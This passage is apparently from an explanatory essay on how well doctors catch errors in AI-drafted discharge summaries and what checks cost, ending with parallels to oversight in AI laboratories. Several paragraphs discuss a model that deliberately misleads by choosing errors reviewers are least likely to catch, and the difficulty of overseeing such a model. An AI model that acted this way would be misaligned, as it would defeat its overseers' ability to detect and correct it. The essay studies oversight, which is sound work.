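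The rule also treats *c* as fixed, but it probably falls as errors become rarer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to help judges who know that an AI is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Suppose a better system makes serious errors in 1% of summaries, and doctors who rarely see an error catch only 10% of them. Nine errors get through per 1,000 summaries, which is an excellent result. Then a faulty software update raises the error rate back to 10%. Until the doctors become more alert, 90 errors get through per 1,000 summaries, more than if they had written the summaries themselves.

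An average catch rate can also hide errors that every reviewer misses. The draft-first doctors leave 60 errors, and if a second doctor caught 40% of those, 36 would remain. But suppose 50 of the original 100 errors are omissions that nobody can spot from the draft, and each doctor catches 80% of the other 50. The first doctor still catches 40 errors, but the second catches only eight more, leaving 52. A third could catch at most two more. Doctors who write unaided also leave things out, but their omissions vary from doctor to doctor, whereas one AI system may make the same kind of omission in every hospital that uses it.

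The arithmetic doesn't apply to a draft that its author designed to mislead. The author would choose errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. People in Beck's experiment caught only 31% of the hardest errors. If all 100 errors were that hard, 69 would remain, though an average across accidental errors might have suggested far fewer. The author could also choose the most harmful errors, while the rule counts every serious error equally. In Michael's study, dishonest human advisers deceived judges 40% of the time, even though the judges knew the adviser might be lying.

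None of the hospital studies found deliberately misleading drafts, and accidental errors are a much more likely problem in a discharge summary. The possibility of deception matters more in AI laboratories, where one purpose of oversight is to find out whether a model is deceptive. The rate at which reviewers catch accidental errors is poor evidence of whether they would catch deception.

### What the checks catch and what they cost

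Source-first review uses up much of the time that a draft could save, because the reviewer has to read the record. There is no good evidence that it helps reviewers catch more errors, so the better reason to do it is that the reviewer will know the case afterwards. It makes most sense when she will have to answer questions, testify or choose a treatment.

Having reviewers record a judgement before they see the draft takes little extra time. After reading the record, a doctor might need two minutes to note the main events and any concerns. *Show me the evidence* (2026) groups this kind of step, called cognitive forcing, with methods that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite research in which deciding before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance. Pesapane's result conflicts with this, so it is uncertain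 whether the step would protect against over-reliance, but the hospital would have the doctor's note to compare with the summary she signs.

Linking each statement to its source makes checking faster. The best evidence on what such links might do comes from Jain and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind. They asked people to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker, and focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was low. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, showing people only its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. The same material did not lower their accuracy when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

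Also showing raters the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to about 85% when the fact-checker was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong, despite several warnings that the information could mislead them. Showing two opposing AI arguments, a short form of debate, neither helped nor hurt. Once the raters had practice, quotations alone no longer helped them, and the full display with a confidence score made them less accurate than they were with no help.

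A discharge summary with links is closer to the full display than to the quotations alone, because the doctor reads the AI's conclusion along with the evidence. Links might therefore help her less than the best result suggests. Seeing the relevant entries before the AI's account of them would probably help her more.

The pilot by Verma and colleagues tested summaries that listed their source notes at the bottom. Physicians valued these references for checking, but some wanted to see each source by hovering over the text instead of scrolling down to find it. All the summaries had references, so the pilot can't show whether the references improved accuracy.

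NYU Langone, the health system where Small's residents worked, has since linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original note. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that it also plans a randomised trial of how the tool affects the quality of notes and the time doctors spend on them. The trial would be more informative if it also counted how often doctors open the links.

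Links from the draft's sentences to the source notes help doctors catch confabulations but not omissions. A doctor who opens a link can see that the note doesn't support the sentence, but if the draft leaves out a fall, there is no sentence to link. Software could list the entries that no sentence cites, but with several hundred entries in the record, most of that list would be unimportant.

A hospital could measure its reviewers directly by planting errors in a few drafts, such as a false dose or the deletion of an important event. It would count how many the doctors correct and restore the right text before anyone uses the summary. If they caught 40 of 100 planted errors, the hospital could be fairly sure that *c* was between 30% and 50% for errors of that kind. Planting 100 errors would take 5,000 drafts if only one draft in 50 had one, to keep errors rare.

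Planting errors in AI drafts to test whether doctors catch them could let an error reach a patient. Using old cases avoids this risk, and Jain and colleagues similarly scored their raters on sentences whose answers the researchers already knew. But doctors may read more carefully when they know they are being tested. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, unlike the obvious errors that police departments can plant with Draft One. Even realistic planted errors can't show whether doctors would catch kinds of errors that nobody has anticipated.

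A hospital can find such errors by having a second doctor redo a random sample of summaries. The hospital chooses the cases after the first doctor has signed the summaries, so that reviewers can't take special care over them. The second doctor writes each summary from the record without seeing the draft or the signed version, and a third doctor uses the record to settle any differences. If the hospital has also kept the AI's original drafts, it can estimate all three quantities in the rule: how often drafts are wrong, how many errors reviewers catch, and how often people err when they write alone.

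Having doctors redo a sample of summaries without the AI draft is the most informative check and also the slowest. If each summary takes 30 minutes, redoing 20 cases out of every 1,000 takes 10 hours, not counting the time to resolve differences between the two versions. If 6% of signed summaries still contain a serious error, those 20 cases will include only about one. Estimating that 6% to within two percentage points would take roughly 540 cases, or 270 hours. A group of hospitals could share that work over a year, and it would give the doctors some of the unaided practice they otherwise lose.

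Independently redoing tasks to check an AI's work would be much harder for AI laboratories than for hospitals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. If an engineer needed the same time for each task, redoing 100 of them would take 1,600 hours, or most of a working year. Laboratories therefore have more reason than hospitals to develop critics and debates that work when the reviewer hasn't done the task herself. They also have more to lose if those methods fail against a model that is trying to mislead them.
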